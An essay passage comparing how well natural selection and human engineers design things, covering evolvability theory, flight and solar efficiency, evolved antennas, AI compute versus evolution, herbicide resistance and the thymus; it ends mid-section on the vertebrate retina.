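In each generation, the population tests a limited number of mutated circuits on a limited number of experiences. It adopts one that scores noticeably better than the present circuit or, if none does, one that scores about as well. A set of ideal responses is evolvable if the population can get as close as we like to any of them, from any starting circuit, with high probability. The numbers of mutants, experiences and generations must also grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of proteins, n, such as n². If they had to grow like 2ⁿ, 100 proteins would require about 10³⁰ trials instead of 10,000.

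Suppose the cell should make the protein only when proteins 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and each is present half the time. A circuit that always makes the protein is wrong in seven eighths of cases. Checking for protein 1 reduces this to three eighths, also checking for protein 2 reduces it to one eighth, and checking for all three eliminates the errors. Valiant proved that rules of this kind are evolvable when all combinations are equally common.

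Now suppose the cell should make the protein only when an odd number of the proteins on a certain list are present. A circuit whose list is wrong by even one protein responds correctly exactly half the time, no better than a circuit whose list is completely wrong. Every wrong list therefore scores 0, so selection cannot favor lists that are closer to the right one. With five proteins there are only 32 lists, so a population could try them all, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰. Valiant shows that no way of encoding the circuits or choosing the mutations makes these rules evolvable, and better links between genes would not solve the problem either.

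A person with a notebook could solve it easily. She would record which proteins were present in each case and what the best response was. After somewhat more than 100 varied cases, she could usually find the list by solving a set of linear equations. This works because she sees the individual cases, whereas selection depends only on how well each circuit does overall. Valiant proves that everything evolvable in his sense is also learnable, but these odd-number rules are learnable without being evolvable. Engineers therefore have a provable advantage that doesn't depend on foresight.

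Odd-number rules may seem unnatural in biology. Valiant agrees and treats this as a prediction, since organisms should not rely on mechanisms that evolution can't feasibly find. He suggests that real evolution proceeds in stages, each toward a target that the environment and earlier stages have made reachable. His positive results cover only simple rules, and only when all combinations are equally common, so they don't show that an eye is evolvable.

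### Selection as a learning algorithm

Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, in *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014), found a known learning algorithm in the standard equations for natural selection with sex. The multiplicative weights update algorithm is a method for choosing repeatedly among options without knowing which is best. An investor who used it would divide her money among several funds, shift some toward those that did well in each round, and repeat. In general,

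new share = old share × (1 + ε × payoff) / (1 + ε × average payoff),

where ε determines how strongly she reacts to the latest results.

In the evolutionary version, each gene is a player and its variants are the options. A variant's share is its frequency in the population, and ε is the strength of selection. The payoff depends on how well the variant does on average with the currently common variants of other genes. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), an earlier paper by the same researchers, calls this average the variant's "mixability." Without sex, selection favors the best whole combinations of genes, but sex keeps breaking these up, so a variant has to work well with many different variants of other genes.

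*On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) gives a numerical example with two genes. One variant of the first gene starts with a 25 percent share. Its fitness is 1.5 when paired with one variant of the second gene, which has a 40 percent share, and 1.2 when paired with the other. Its average fitness is therefore 1.32, against 1.005 for the whole population, so its share rises to 0.25 × 1.32/1.005, or 32.8 percent.

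The original proof assumed an infinite population, no mutation and only tiny differences in fitness. Meir and Parkes showed that the match also holds when fitness differences are large. But they found that any population that settles down has the property the algorithm supposedly maximizes, wherever it settles, so the property is no evidence that sexual evolution finds especially good combinations. They also note that evolution without sex matches the same algorithm, with a single player whose options are whole genomes. Christos Papadimitriou, one of the original researchers, believed that part of the role of sex is to carry out the algorithm, but Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of Life* (2014) reported that he had not yet proved this.

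The match is a good reason to call natural selection a learning algorithm, but it gives no reason to think that evolution gets better at searching, because the updating rule never changes and the original model has no new mutations. Watson and Szathmáry's claim is about which variants arise, so it needs separate evidence, such as that from the bacteria.

### Tyler's argument that evolution can see

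Tim Tyler gives a different reason for thinking that evolution has improved, which is that engineers and animals that choose mates have foresight. In *Evolution Sees!*, he considers the objection that a whole can lack the properties of its parts, as a flock of seagulls has no beak, and that the animals' many predictions might cancel out. Tyler replies that forecasts of snow in England and in Australia are different predictions, so averaging them makes no sense, and that many individuals usually predict events better than any one does. This is a fair reply to the claim that predictions cancel out, but it doesn't show that a population has foresight about its own design. A female who chooses a healthy mate may be predicting how her next brood will do, but however many females do this, none is predicting what the population will need in a thousand generations.

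Another objection is that intelligent choices are too weak to affect evolution much. Tyler answers that humans now significantly influence its course and could, for example, mobilize against an approaching meteorite. They could, but this would be planning by people. Tyler uses "evolution" for any repeated process of reproduction, variation and selection, including engineering, so this answer doesn't address how evolution compares with human designers.

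Genetic engineering fits his argument best, because a person plans the mutation itself and later generations inherit it. When an engineer gives a crop a gene for disease resistance, the crop has that gene because she foresaw its use. In Barnett and colleagues' bacteria, useful variants became common because lineages that produced them too rarely had died out.

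## Which did better where engineers and evolution faced the same problem?

Problems that engineers and evolution have worked on separately are the more informative ones for judging which is the better designer. Adding a resistance gene to a crop doesn't settle the question, because the engineer is improving something that evolution built. AI Impacts, a research group that tries to forecast progress in artificial intelligence, listed 32 problems that both have worked on separately, including jumping, pumping blood, sticking to things and storing energy. In *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), the group set out to learn how long engineers took to reach half of evolution's best performance, to match it and to double it, and whether the first machines to match an animal resembled it. The group has since published figures for flight.

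### What a fair contest needs

"Flying" is too vague a task to compare. One could measure hovering, turning, landing, climbing or time in the air, and the design that does better on one measure may do worse on another. A comparison needs one narrow task and a measure that applies to both evolved and engineered designs.

The comparison should also allow for everything else the designs have to do. A wandering albatross grows from an egg on food its parents catch at sea. It has to stay alive at every stage of growth, replace its worn feathers, find its own food and reproduce. Boeing can buy aluminum from one company and engines from another, and a 747 doesn't have to work until it is fully assembled. If the bird and the airplane used fuel equally well, the bird's design would be more impressive. But engineers have constraints of their own, since an airliner has to carry several hundred people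 and get them to their destination the same day.

Nobody knows how to quantify these constraints, but one can choose tasks where they matter little, or at least work out which side they hold back.

### Flight

In *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), AI Impacts compared two animals with what are now ten machines, on two measures:

distance / energy

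mass × distance / energy

The first measure is how far something flies on a given amount of energy. The second also rises with the weight it moves, including its own. Where the group had several possible inputs, such as takeoff and landing weights, it calculated a pessimistic and an optimistic score, which always differed by less than a factor of ten. Here are the middle estimates for seven of the twelve, with the single figure AI Impacts gives for the Zephyr.

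| Flier | Meters per kilojoule | Kilogram-meters per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.13 | 0.042 |
| *Gossamer Albatross* (human-powered, crossed the English Channel) | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| *Spirit of Butts' Farm* (model plane, crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of gasoline) | 32 | 0.12 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 |
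| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered drone) | 1,490 | 111.7 |

The monarch butterfly beats the 747 by a factor of about 170 million on the first measure and loses by a factor of three on the second. Weight explains nearly all of the difference. A monarch weighs 0.6 grams and a 747 nearly 300 tons, and moving a light thing takes less energy than moving a heavy one. The second measure is a better test of design because the first mostly ranks fliers by size.

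The figures for the butterfly are also uncertain. AI Impacts calls them "very rough" in *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020). According to *Flights of wonder*, a blog post about the project, researchers sometimes estimate how monarchs fly by sticking plasticine to dead ones until the weight and balance are right.

When AI Impacts first published the comparison, the 747 was the best machine on the second measure, and the albatross beat it by a factor of between 1.7 and 7.7. *Flights of wonder* concluded that "Evolution mostly won." In 2022 the group added the Zephyr S, a drone with a 25-meter wingspan that stays in the stratosphere for weeks, and this put engineers ahead by a factor of 50.

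The Zephyr's lead probably isn't real. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides a flight of 56,000 kilometers by the energy in one full charge of the drone's battery, about 37,600 kilojoules (24 kilograms at 435 watt-hours per kilogram). But the flight lasted 26 days, and Airbus says the Zephyr runs entirely on solar power and recharges its battery so that it can fly at night. By this method, the same airplane would have scored twice as high on a flight twice as long.

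A little physics confirms that something is wrong. In level flight, lift equals weight, and the energy used is the drag times the distance, divided by the share of the energy that the engine turns into useful work. Therefore

score × 9.8 = (lift / drag) × engine efficiency,

where the score is the second measure and 9.8 is the strength of gravity. For the 747 this comes to about 6, which fits an airliner with a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 or so and engines that are about a third efficient. For the Zephyr it comes to nearly 1,100. Even with a perfect motor, the drone would need more than a thousand times as much lift as drag, and the best gliders manage about 70.

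If the battery emptied every night, the flight used 26 charges instead of one, and the score falls to 4.3. If flying by day also takes as much energy as flying by night, the score falls to about 2.1, almost exactly the albatross's. AI Impacts also leaves out the energy that the albatross takes from the wind. The comparison doesn't contain the figures needed to count all the energy that both use. The best machine and the best animal may well be about equal on this measure, but there is too little evidence to say which is better.

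AI Impacts treats the results as weak evidence. It picked its examples informally, and none of them was built or evolved only to score well on these two measures. An albatross that never had to land, feed a chick or fold its wings might do considerably better, and so might an airliner that carried no passengers.

A narrower study avoids some of these problems by comparing only wings. Nature World News' *Hummingbirds Outperform Tiny Helicopters* (2014) describes how engineers and biologists compared wings from museum specimens of hummingbirds with the blades of the Black Hornet, a 16-gram helicopter that the British army used for surveillance. They measured how much lift each produced for a given amount of drag. The best birds outperformed the helicopter, but the typical hummingbird was only on par with it. Evolution also faced a constraint that the engineers didn't, because a bird has to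 grow its wings from protein. But on this one task, tens of millions of years of selection for hovering had given evolution at most a modest lead over people who had been building helicopters for less than a century.

### Leaves and solar panels

Plants and solar panels both collect energy from sunlight, but panels deliver electricity, while plants store the energy in chemical bonds. Blankenship, Tiede and Barber (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, made the tasks comparable by supposing that the panel's current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. That reaction stores almost exactly as much energy per electron as photosynthesis does. The efficiency over a whole year is then

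0.18 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 0.14.

A typical silicon panel in 2011 turned 18 percent of the energy in strong sunlight into electricity. The changing angle of the sun reduces that output by 5 percent, and good equipment for splitting water was about 80 percent efficient. A mismatch between the voltage the panels supply and the voltage the reaction needs wastes 20 to 30 percent of what remains, which leaves 10 or 11 percent of the sunlight's energy.

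Blankenship and colleagues calculated the efficiency of plants by dividing the energy in a year's harvest by the energy in the sunlight that fell on the field. Crops rarely exceed 1 percent, and microscopic algae in specially built tanks reach about 3 percent. Solar panels used to make fuel were about ten times as efficient as crops, and their lead has grown since. Good commercial panels now convert roughly 23 percent of sunlight to electricity, which would raise the share stored as fuel to about 13 percent.

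The size of the panels' lead depends on the period measured. Most crops store energy only during a growing season, so a full-year comparison includes some sunlight that falls on bare soil. At the height of growth, plants such as wheat reach an efficiency of 3.5 percent, and plants such as corn, which use a different chemical route, reach 4.3 percent. The 2011 panels are only two to three times as efficient as that.

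The comparison also puts plants at a disadvantage because it counts the energy used in construction only for them. Corn uses much of the energy it captures to grow and maintain itself, and the harvest is what remains, but the panel's score doesn't subtract the energy used to build the factory and make the glass and silicon. Blankenship and colleagues wanted to compare the systems over their whole lives, but found that published estimates used such different methods that they couldn't be combined. Plants can also reproduce, which no solar panel can do.

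Still, photosynthesis has weaknesses that the need to grow cannot fully explain. Plants use only visible light, which carries about half the energy in sunlight. They also absorb light with two molecular systems connected in series. Because both absorb much the same colors, they compete for light, which cuts the efficiency nearly in half. An engineer would tune them to different colors, as engineers do when they stack two kinds of solar cell.

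Blankenship and colleagues suspect that "legacy biochemistry" is part of the trouble. The first photosynthetic organisms inherited chemical machinery from ancestors that didn't use light, and it was never well suited to photosynthesis. Replacing it would require many changes at once, so plants may be at a local optimum.

Under the best conditions, nearly every particle of light that a photosynthetic organism absorbs leads to a stable chemical product. Plants also do well given their basic layout. Known losses limit the efficiency of wheat-like plants to about 4.6 percent and corn-like plants to 6 percent, and at the height of growth both reach 70 to 75 percent of those limits. The solar panels of 2011 reached 56 percent of the 32 percent that is theoretically possible for their type. This comparison favors the plants, because their limits already allow for known losses and the panels' limit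 doesn't. Still, it suggests that evolution did worse here mainly because of the plants' basic layout, not because the details were poorly adjusted.

Plants and solar panels were also optimized for different things. Selection favors a wild plant that outgrows and shades its neighbors, even if the whole field then captures less energy. Farmers have bred crops for grain and fruit, not for the total energy in the harvest. Solar panel engineers were trying to maximize the quantity that Blankenship and colleagues measured.

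### Selection in a computer

Researchers can avoid the complications of eggs, chicks and neighbors by running selection in a computer. As in Dawkins's weasel program, the computer makes altered copies of a design and keeps those that score best on a test. Researchers call this test a fitness function, although here it measures how well a design does what they want, not how many offspring it has. Evolution and engineers can then work on the same task with the same materials.

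Engineers and evolutionary programs both designed antennas for NASA's Space Technology 5, a mission with three small satellites that needed to send data to Earth. The mission's contractor designed one by hand, a quadrifilar helix, which is four wires wound into a spiral. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center ran two evolutionary programs on the same requirements. One evolved a branching set of instructions for building an antenna, and the other evolved a list of numbers that described its shape. Searches like these go through millions of simulated designs, far more than an engineer would consider.

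Lohn, Hornby and colleagues built and tested the best antenna from each program. According to Hornby, Lohn and Linden, both outperformed the contractor's antenna. Then the satellites' planned orbit changed, and the antennas no longer suited it. The team adjusted the fitness function and ran the programs again, which took less than a month, according to SpaceRef's *'Borg' Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna*. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* states that the satellites launched in March 2006.

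Selection produced the better antenna, though the contractor almost certainly needed fewer trials. The case also shows that selection is slow in nature largely because animals take months or years to reproduce, whereas a program can test a generation of simulated antennas very quickly.

But this was one antenna from one contractor, and the people who reported the win had written the winning programs. They had also chosen the antenna's basic form, and the simulator that scored each design relied on a century of physics. It is fairer to describe the contest as between engineers who used selection and engineers who didn't. Those who used selection won, and they also responded faster when the client changed his mind.

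Programs like these don't always do what their programmers intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about this from more than 50 researchers. In one, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving, and scored them by their speed over the ground. He expected them to grow legs or slither. Instead they evolved tall, rigid bodies and scored highly by falling over, since a tall body moves fast as it topples. Sims had to change the test so that falling no longer counted.

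An engineer given the same specification would have known that he didn't mean this, and would probably have dismissed the design. Evolution found it because it had no knowledge of his intention. Whether evolution did better than an engineer depends on whether the score or the intention defines the task. This gap doesn't arise in nature, because nobody intended anything by reproduction. The stories are limited evidence of how often evolution surprises people, since Lehman and colleagues chose the best of 90 submissions, and people had little reason to submit stories about programs that did what everyone expected.

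Selection has done much worse at writing software. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, looked for any program that evolution had produced from scratch and that would take an experienced programmer at least an hour to write, but found none. One evolutionary system needed 5,700 generations to write a program that printed "hi", and its code still included stray characters with errors such as unmatched brackets. Another, which printed "I love all humans", took 6,057,200 generations.

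Dawkins's weasel program found a longer phrase in at most 64 generations. It changed the letters directly, so a correct letter stayed useful whatever happened to the others. The other system had to change the code that prints the letters, where one altered instruction can garble everything after it. A human programmer could write either program in a minute. Some newer systems, such as AlphaEvolve, do evolve useful software, but they use a language model trained on human code to propose mutations.

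The results for the three kinds of task fit what the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest. A small change to an antenna's bends usually changes its performance only slightly, so selection can improve it in small steps, while engineers have trouble predicting the best shape by reasoning alone. Small improvements are harder to find in a program because slightly changing an instruction usually makes it fail. Wings and leaves are in between, since evolution could adjust their details but couldn't easily replace their basic plan.

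### Making intelligence

Lehman and colleagues named three abilities that evolution had produced and engineers had not as of 2018: reproducing reliably, exploring the real world independently, and thinking as well as a human. Engineers have since made little progress on reliable reproduction. They have made a great deal of progress on human-level thinking, which some people had predicted by comparing engineers with evolution.

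Hans Moravec, who works on robots, compared the problem to flight. Birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an airplane, and human brains prove the same about intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the argument roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution.
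3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. Therefore, engineers will probably produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

The third premise depends on engineers searching better than evolution does. Evolution was not directed at intelligence and often selected against it, because a clever brain uses a lot of energy and takes longer to mature. Much of the selection was for other things, as in the endless contest between parasites and immune systems. The chemistry that powers a cell also had to evolve, whereas engineers can plug a computer into the wall.

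Shulman and Bostrom were more worried about the second premise. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Either way, everyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved here may tell us nothing about how hard it was.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. By Bayes' rule,

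new odds = old odds × (chance of our evidence if intelligence is easy / chance if it is hard).

Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all actual observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. All such beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. If we add the self-indication assumption, our existence favors theories that imply many observers like us, and the fraction is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who reasons this way should be practically certain that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve, even if all the biological evidence pointed the other way. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence.

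Shulman and Bostrom suggest looking at abilities that evolved more than once, because our own existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses can remember, communicate and use tools. Crows and elephants are clever too, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. These cases make it less likely that memory or tool use was the hard part of evolving intelligence. But all these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, so the lucky step may have been the evolution of nerve cells, or the step from a crow's abilities to a human's. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that intelligence might still be exceptionally hard to evolve, but that the argument should make people somewhat more confident in machine intelligence.

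Engineers have since built AI systems that match or outperform human experts at many intellectual tasks, so we no longer need evolution as evidence that such machines are feasible. The objection still matters for judging evolution, though. If Earth was one lucky planet among a vast number, the total search needed to evolve intelligence includes the search on all the planets where intelligence didn't evolve.

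Even on one planet the cost was enormous. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who wanted to forecast when AI would transform the economy, estimated it in a 2020 report. As Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor*, explain, she counted all the computation in animals' nervous systems, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. Her estimate was

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations.

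This assumes that testing an animal's brain takes as much computation as simulating its whole mental life. Shulman and Bostrom's figures imply a total between about 10³⁸ and 10⁵¹, depending mainly on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that anyone who repeated evolution in a computer would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings, which evolution did not have to do. But engineers could use much simpler surroundings and test only for intelligence.

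The models of 2026 took far less computation than this to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable in the world. That is at least 10¹⁵ times less than Cotra's figure for evolution. Outsiders had often guessed higher. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a model that is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, but even this would be lower than Cotra's figure by a factor of nearly 10¹⁴. Both numbers are also well below Cotra's forecast in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) that an AI able to transform the economy would take between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ operations to train with the methods of the time, if it resembled existing neural networks.

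Better engineering explains only part of the gap. The models learn from text that people wrote, so they start with the results of a great deal of earlier thinking. The 10²⁶ operations also cover only the training of the finished model, not failed experiments or the researchers' work, whereas Cotra's figure includes every animal that died without descendants. Evolution's product can also do things the models can't, such as grow from a single cell and run for a day on a few meals.

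Another of Cotra's comparisons gives the opposite ranking. It uses the computation that one human brain performs while it matures, which Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calls the lifetime anchor. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, so twenty years come to about 6 × 10²³ operations. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations used about 160 times as many. Engineers have produced something intelligent with much less computation than evolution used, but the brain that evolution produced may still need less computation to learn.

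## When has underrating evolution led to wrong predictions?

Orgel's second rule, "Evolution is cleverer than you are," can also be used to make predictions. In the passage that DBx quotes, Dennett said that biologists had mistaken good designs for bad ones "time and again." If he was right, it would be sensible to bet against any expert who calls an organ useless or predicts that evolution won't solve some problem.

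A proper test would collect many such predictions before anyone knew the outcomes, and then count the failures. The famous cases are a biased sample, because people remember the experts who were wrong. An organ that everyone calls useless, and that stays useless, makes a dull story. But the famous cases can still show what kind of mistake the experts made. Two faulty inferences could be responsible:

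1. No mind directs evolution, so its products are probably poor.
2. No mind directs evolution, so it will never find the solution to a hard problem.

The first inference, that a process without a mind must produce poor designs, fails because the quality of a design depends on how many variants selection has tested and whether small improvements were available. Neither requires a mind. The second inference assumes that a process can't reach a solution without aiming at it, but fish evolved round lenses without aiming at them. People can also make the same wrong predictions without either inference, because they don't know what an organ does or how large a population is.

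### Weeds and glyphosate

Glyphosate, the weedkiller in the original Roundup, kills most plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make certain amino acids. It came into use in the 1970s. In *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance*, Bradshaw, Padgette and colleagues (1997) asked why weeds had not evolved resistance to it and argued that they were unlikely to. All four researchers worked at Monsanto, which sold both glyphosate and crops engineered to survive it.

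They had several reasons. Few plant species are naturally resistant, and farmers had used glyphosate heavily for years without a verified case of weeds evolving resistance in the field. It also has little effect in the soil, so weeds that sprout after spraying escape it. Plant breeders had tried to select resistant crops, even deliberately causing mutations, with limited success. Changes that protected the enzyme from glyphosate seemed likely to make a weed less able to survive. The engineered crops had also required complex manipulations that they thought were unlikely to occur in nature.

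The prediction failed quickly. The paper itself cites a 1996 conference report, "Glyphosate resistance in annual ryegrass," which Bradshaw and colleagues presumably didn't count as verified. Resistant marestail turned up in Delaware in 1998, according to CropLife's *Restocking the Herbicides Toolbox*. *Global perspective of herbicide-resistant weeds* (2014) lists 24 resistant species, and CropLife now puts the number in the dozens. Laboratory Equipment's *Study* reports on North American herbicide trials from 1996 to 2021, in which glyphosate became less effective against all seven major weeds studied.

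Glyphosate's long record without resistance was weaker evidence than it looked. According to CropLife, the first herbicide-resistant weeds appeared in the 1960s, about 20 years after farmers began using herbicides. Glyphosate had been on the market for about 20 years in 1997, so one would have expected few cases by then even if resistance was coming.

The engineered crops also changed how farmers used glyphosate. It kills ordinary crops, but farmers could spray it on the new ones while they were growing, and many used no other weedkiller for about 15 years. Of the 24 resistant weed species known in 2014, 16 had appeared among these crops.

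The argument from engineering overlooked that weeds could become resistant in a different way from engineered crops. Monsanto's soybeans contain a bacterial gene for a version of glyphosate's target enzyme that the herbicide barely affects. Weeds probably won't acquire that gene by themselves, but Palmer amaranth, a pigweed that infests cotton and soybean fields, became resistant by accumulating extra copies of its own gene for the enzyme, so that it makes more of the enzyme than glyphosate can block. Researchers had already seen this happen in cultured carrot cells, in work that Bradshaw and colleagues cite.

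They treated a problem that was hard for engineers as one that would be hard for weeds, and Orgel's rule is a good warning against that. They don't say in their summary, however, that weeds will fail because evolution is unintelligent. They may also have hoped for a result that suited their employer. Even without these influences, they could easily have gone wrong by judging the odds from laboratory trials, because farmers' fields contain far more weeds.

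### What to expect from a one-in-a-billion mutation

Suppose one seed in a billion carries a mutation that makes the plant resistant. A laboratory that tests 10 million seeds will find 0.01 resistant ones on average, so it has a 99 percent chance of finding none. Its researchers might reasonably report that they tried hard to find a resistant plant and failed.

Now suppose that the same weed sheds 100 billion seeds a year across a farming region. The expected number of resistant seeds is

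100,000,000,000 × (1 / 1,000,000,000) = 100.

The chance that there are none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. A large pigweed can shed hundreds of thousands of seeds, so fewer than a million plants could produce this many.

Most seeds never become plants. If only one in a hundred does, the region gets an average of one resistant plant a year. The chance of getting at least one is 63 percent in any year and more than 99.99 percent over ten years. The mutation is still as rare as it was in the laboratory, and it is no more likely to occur in the plants that need it.

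Bradshaw and colleagues were right to consider that resistance can reduce a plant's fitness, but even a large reduction may not matter much in a sprayed field. If a resistant plant makes half as many seeds as its neighbors, but the herbicide kills 999 out of every 1,000 ordinary plants, the resistant plant leaves 500 times as many descendants as an ordinary one. Starting from one in a billion, resistant plants would make up 11 percent of the population after three sprayed generations and 98 percent after four. Unsprayed field edges and seeds lying dormant in the soil would slow this, and resistant plants would become less common in years without spraying.

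The same arithmetic can support a prediction that resistance won't evolve soon. If a plant needed two one-in-a-billion mutations, and neither helped without the other, the region would produce one resistant seed every 10 million years on average. The prediction would rest on the mutation rate, the number of seeds and the uselessness of each mutation alone. Evolution's lack of a mind wouldn't support it, because evolution is just as mindless when 100 resistant seeds appear every year.

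Herbicides also offer a less biased sample than the famous stories. The International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database (2026) groups them by site of action, the part of a plant's biology that they disrupt. Weeds have evolved resistance at 21 of the 31 known sites, and 273 species are resistant to at least one herbicide. Someone who had predicted resistance at every site would have been right about 21 so far. The prediction could still come true for the other ten, some of which may involve herbicides that farmers have used too little or too recently for a fair test.

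### The thymus in infants

The thymus is an organ behind the breastbone that is large in infants and gradually turns to fat. *Revisiting Thymus Function* (Miller, 2014) recounts that doctors in the early twentieth century didn't know its normal size. They had mostly seen it in autopsies of infants who had died of illnesses such as diphtheria, and the stress of illness shrinks it. When a healthy infant died under anesthesia, they found a large thymus and blamed it for the death. Some doctors used radiation to shrink the thymus in children, a few of whom later developed thyroid cancer.

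By 1960, immunologists believed that the thymus had become a vestigial organ where white blood cells went to die. At a symposium that year on the cells of the immune system, attended by the leading people in the field, nobody mentioned it. They had experimental reasons for ignoring it. Thymus cells were poor at starting immune reactions when researchers transferred them to other animals, and unlike the spleen and lymph nodes, the thymus didn't produce antibodies. Most importantly, adult animals seemed to have normal immunity after surgeons removed the thymus.

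Jacques Miller found the mistake while studying a virus that causes leukemia in mice. The virus worked best in newborns, so he removed the thymus at birth to find out whether the virus needed that organ to multiply. Many of the mice wasted away after weaning, even without the virus. They had too few lymphocytes, the white blood cells that recognize foreign tissue, and they accepted skin grafts from unrelated mice and even from rats. A transplanted thymus prevented the problem. Miller concluded in 1961 that the young thymus produces the cells that much of the immune system depends on.

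Peter Medawar, one of the world's leading immunologists, was not convinced. In 1963 he still expected that people would come to regard the lymphocytes in the thymus as "an evolutionary accident of no very great significance." Other critics suggested that Miller's mice were sickly or that the result held for only one strain, but several laboratories soon reproduced it.

Medawar's phrase comes close to the first faulty inference, since someone who thinks evolution is careless will more easily believe in an accident. The main error, though, was testing the organ at the wrong age. Lymphocytes live a long time, so an adult that loses its thymus still has a large stock of them. When Miller and others destroyed that stock with radiation and gave the animals new bone marrow, adults without a thymus couldn't rebuild their immune systems properly. Someone with a very high opinion of evolution could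 also have removed the thymus from healthy adults and drawn the same wrong conclusion.

### The thymus in adults

Many doctors continued to believe that adults did not need the thymus. Kameron Kooshesh told the Harvard Gazette that, as a medical student on the surgery wards, he was taught that the adult thymus is vestigial. Surgeons sometimes remove it just to reach the heart more easily.

Early data supported this. *Thymectomy and cancer* (Vessey, Doll and colleagues, 1979) describes the first follow-up of 383 British patients who had their thymus removed between 1942 and 1964 to treat myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. By the end of 1967, five had died of cancers outside the thymus, compared with 5.5 expected from national figures.

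In 2023, Kooshesh and his colleagues published a larger study, summarized in Massachusetts General Hospital's *Study Reveals Unexpected Importance of the Thymus in Adults* (2023). They compared 1,146 adults whose thymus had been removed with 1,146 similar patients who had undergone other heart or chest surgery. Within five years, 8.1 percent of the patients without a thymus had died, compared with 2.8 percent of the others, and 7.4 percent had developed cancer, compared with 3.7 percent. Blood tests in a small subgroup also showed that patients without a thymus made fewer new T cells, the immune cells that mature in the thymus. David Scadden, who led the research, said that the organ is "absolutely required for health."

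That conclusion was too strong. Surgeons don't remove the thymus from people at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In *Deep dive into the NEJM study suggesting health consequences after thymectomy*, Detterbeck and Kaminski question how Kooshesh and his colleagues chose and matched the comparison group, though they accept the evidence of weaker immune function. The choice of comparison makes a big difference. According to The ASCO Post's *Risk of Death, Cancer, and Autoimmune Disease Among Patients Undergoing Thymectomy*, patients without a thymus were 2.9 times as likely to die as the surgical patients in the comparison group. But in a separate analysis of those with more than five years of follow-up, their mortality was about 1.7 times that of the general population.

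Shelly, Ani and colleagues, in *Long-Term Cancer and Mortality After Thymectomy*, then found no increase. They matched 398 patients without a thymus to 398 who had undergone heart bypass or valve surgery. Over five years, the patients without a thymus died at 0.63 times the rate of the heart patients, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.04. That interval doesn't overlap with Kooshesh's, which ran from 1.7 to 4.8, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. But people who need a bypass have diseased hearts, so the comparison may have made the patients without a thymus look healthier than they were.

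More recently, in *Thymic health consequences in adults*, Bernatz, Prudente and colleagues (2026) trained a computer to estimate the condition of the thymus from chest scans of people who still had the organ. Among 25,031 people in a lung cancer screening trial, 13.4 percent of those in the top quarter for thymic health died within 12 years, compared with 25.5 percent of those in the bottom quarter. After adjusting for age, sex, smoking and existing diseases, they still found a 23 percent lower risk of death in the top quarter. In a smaller group of 2,581 people, the link with overall mortality was no longer statistically significant after similar adjustments.

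A shrunken thymus may be a result of poor health as well as a cause, as the diphtheria autopsies showed. In the scans, a shrunken thymus was more closely linked to deaths from heart and circulatory disease than to deaths from lung cancer. But *Adult thymectomy is associated with increased mortality risk from cancer* (Kooshesh, Foy and colleagues, 2025) found that people whose thymus had been removed had a higher risk of death from cancer but not from cardiovascular disease. If losing the thymus doesn't cause heart disease, some of the link in the scans must have another explanation.

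The adult thymus probably does something useful, but it is uncertain how much a person loses when it is removed. Orgel's rule is little help to a surgeon deciding whether to remove it, because there is a case for either choice that makes evolution look clever. The adult organ may be worth leaving in place because evolution has kept it, so it must be useful. But it could also be safe to remove, if the body breaks it down on schedule because it has done its job and maintaining it would waste energy.

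### The backward retina

In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins wrote that any engineer would laugh at the vertebrate retina, because its nerves run in front of the light-sensitive cells. He conceded that vertebrate eyes work reasonably well, but thought "the principle of the thing" would offend an engineer. The biologist George Williams wrote in 1992 that an intelligently designed eye would have no blind spot. *Optimal Optics*, an article in Salvo, a magazine that opposes evolutionary theory, quotes both men.

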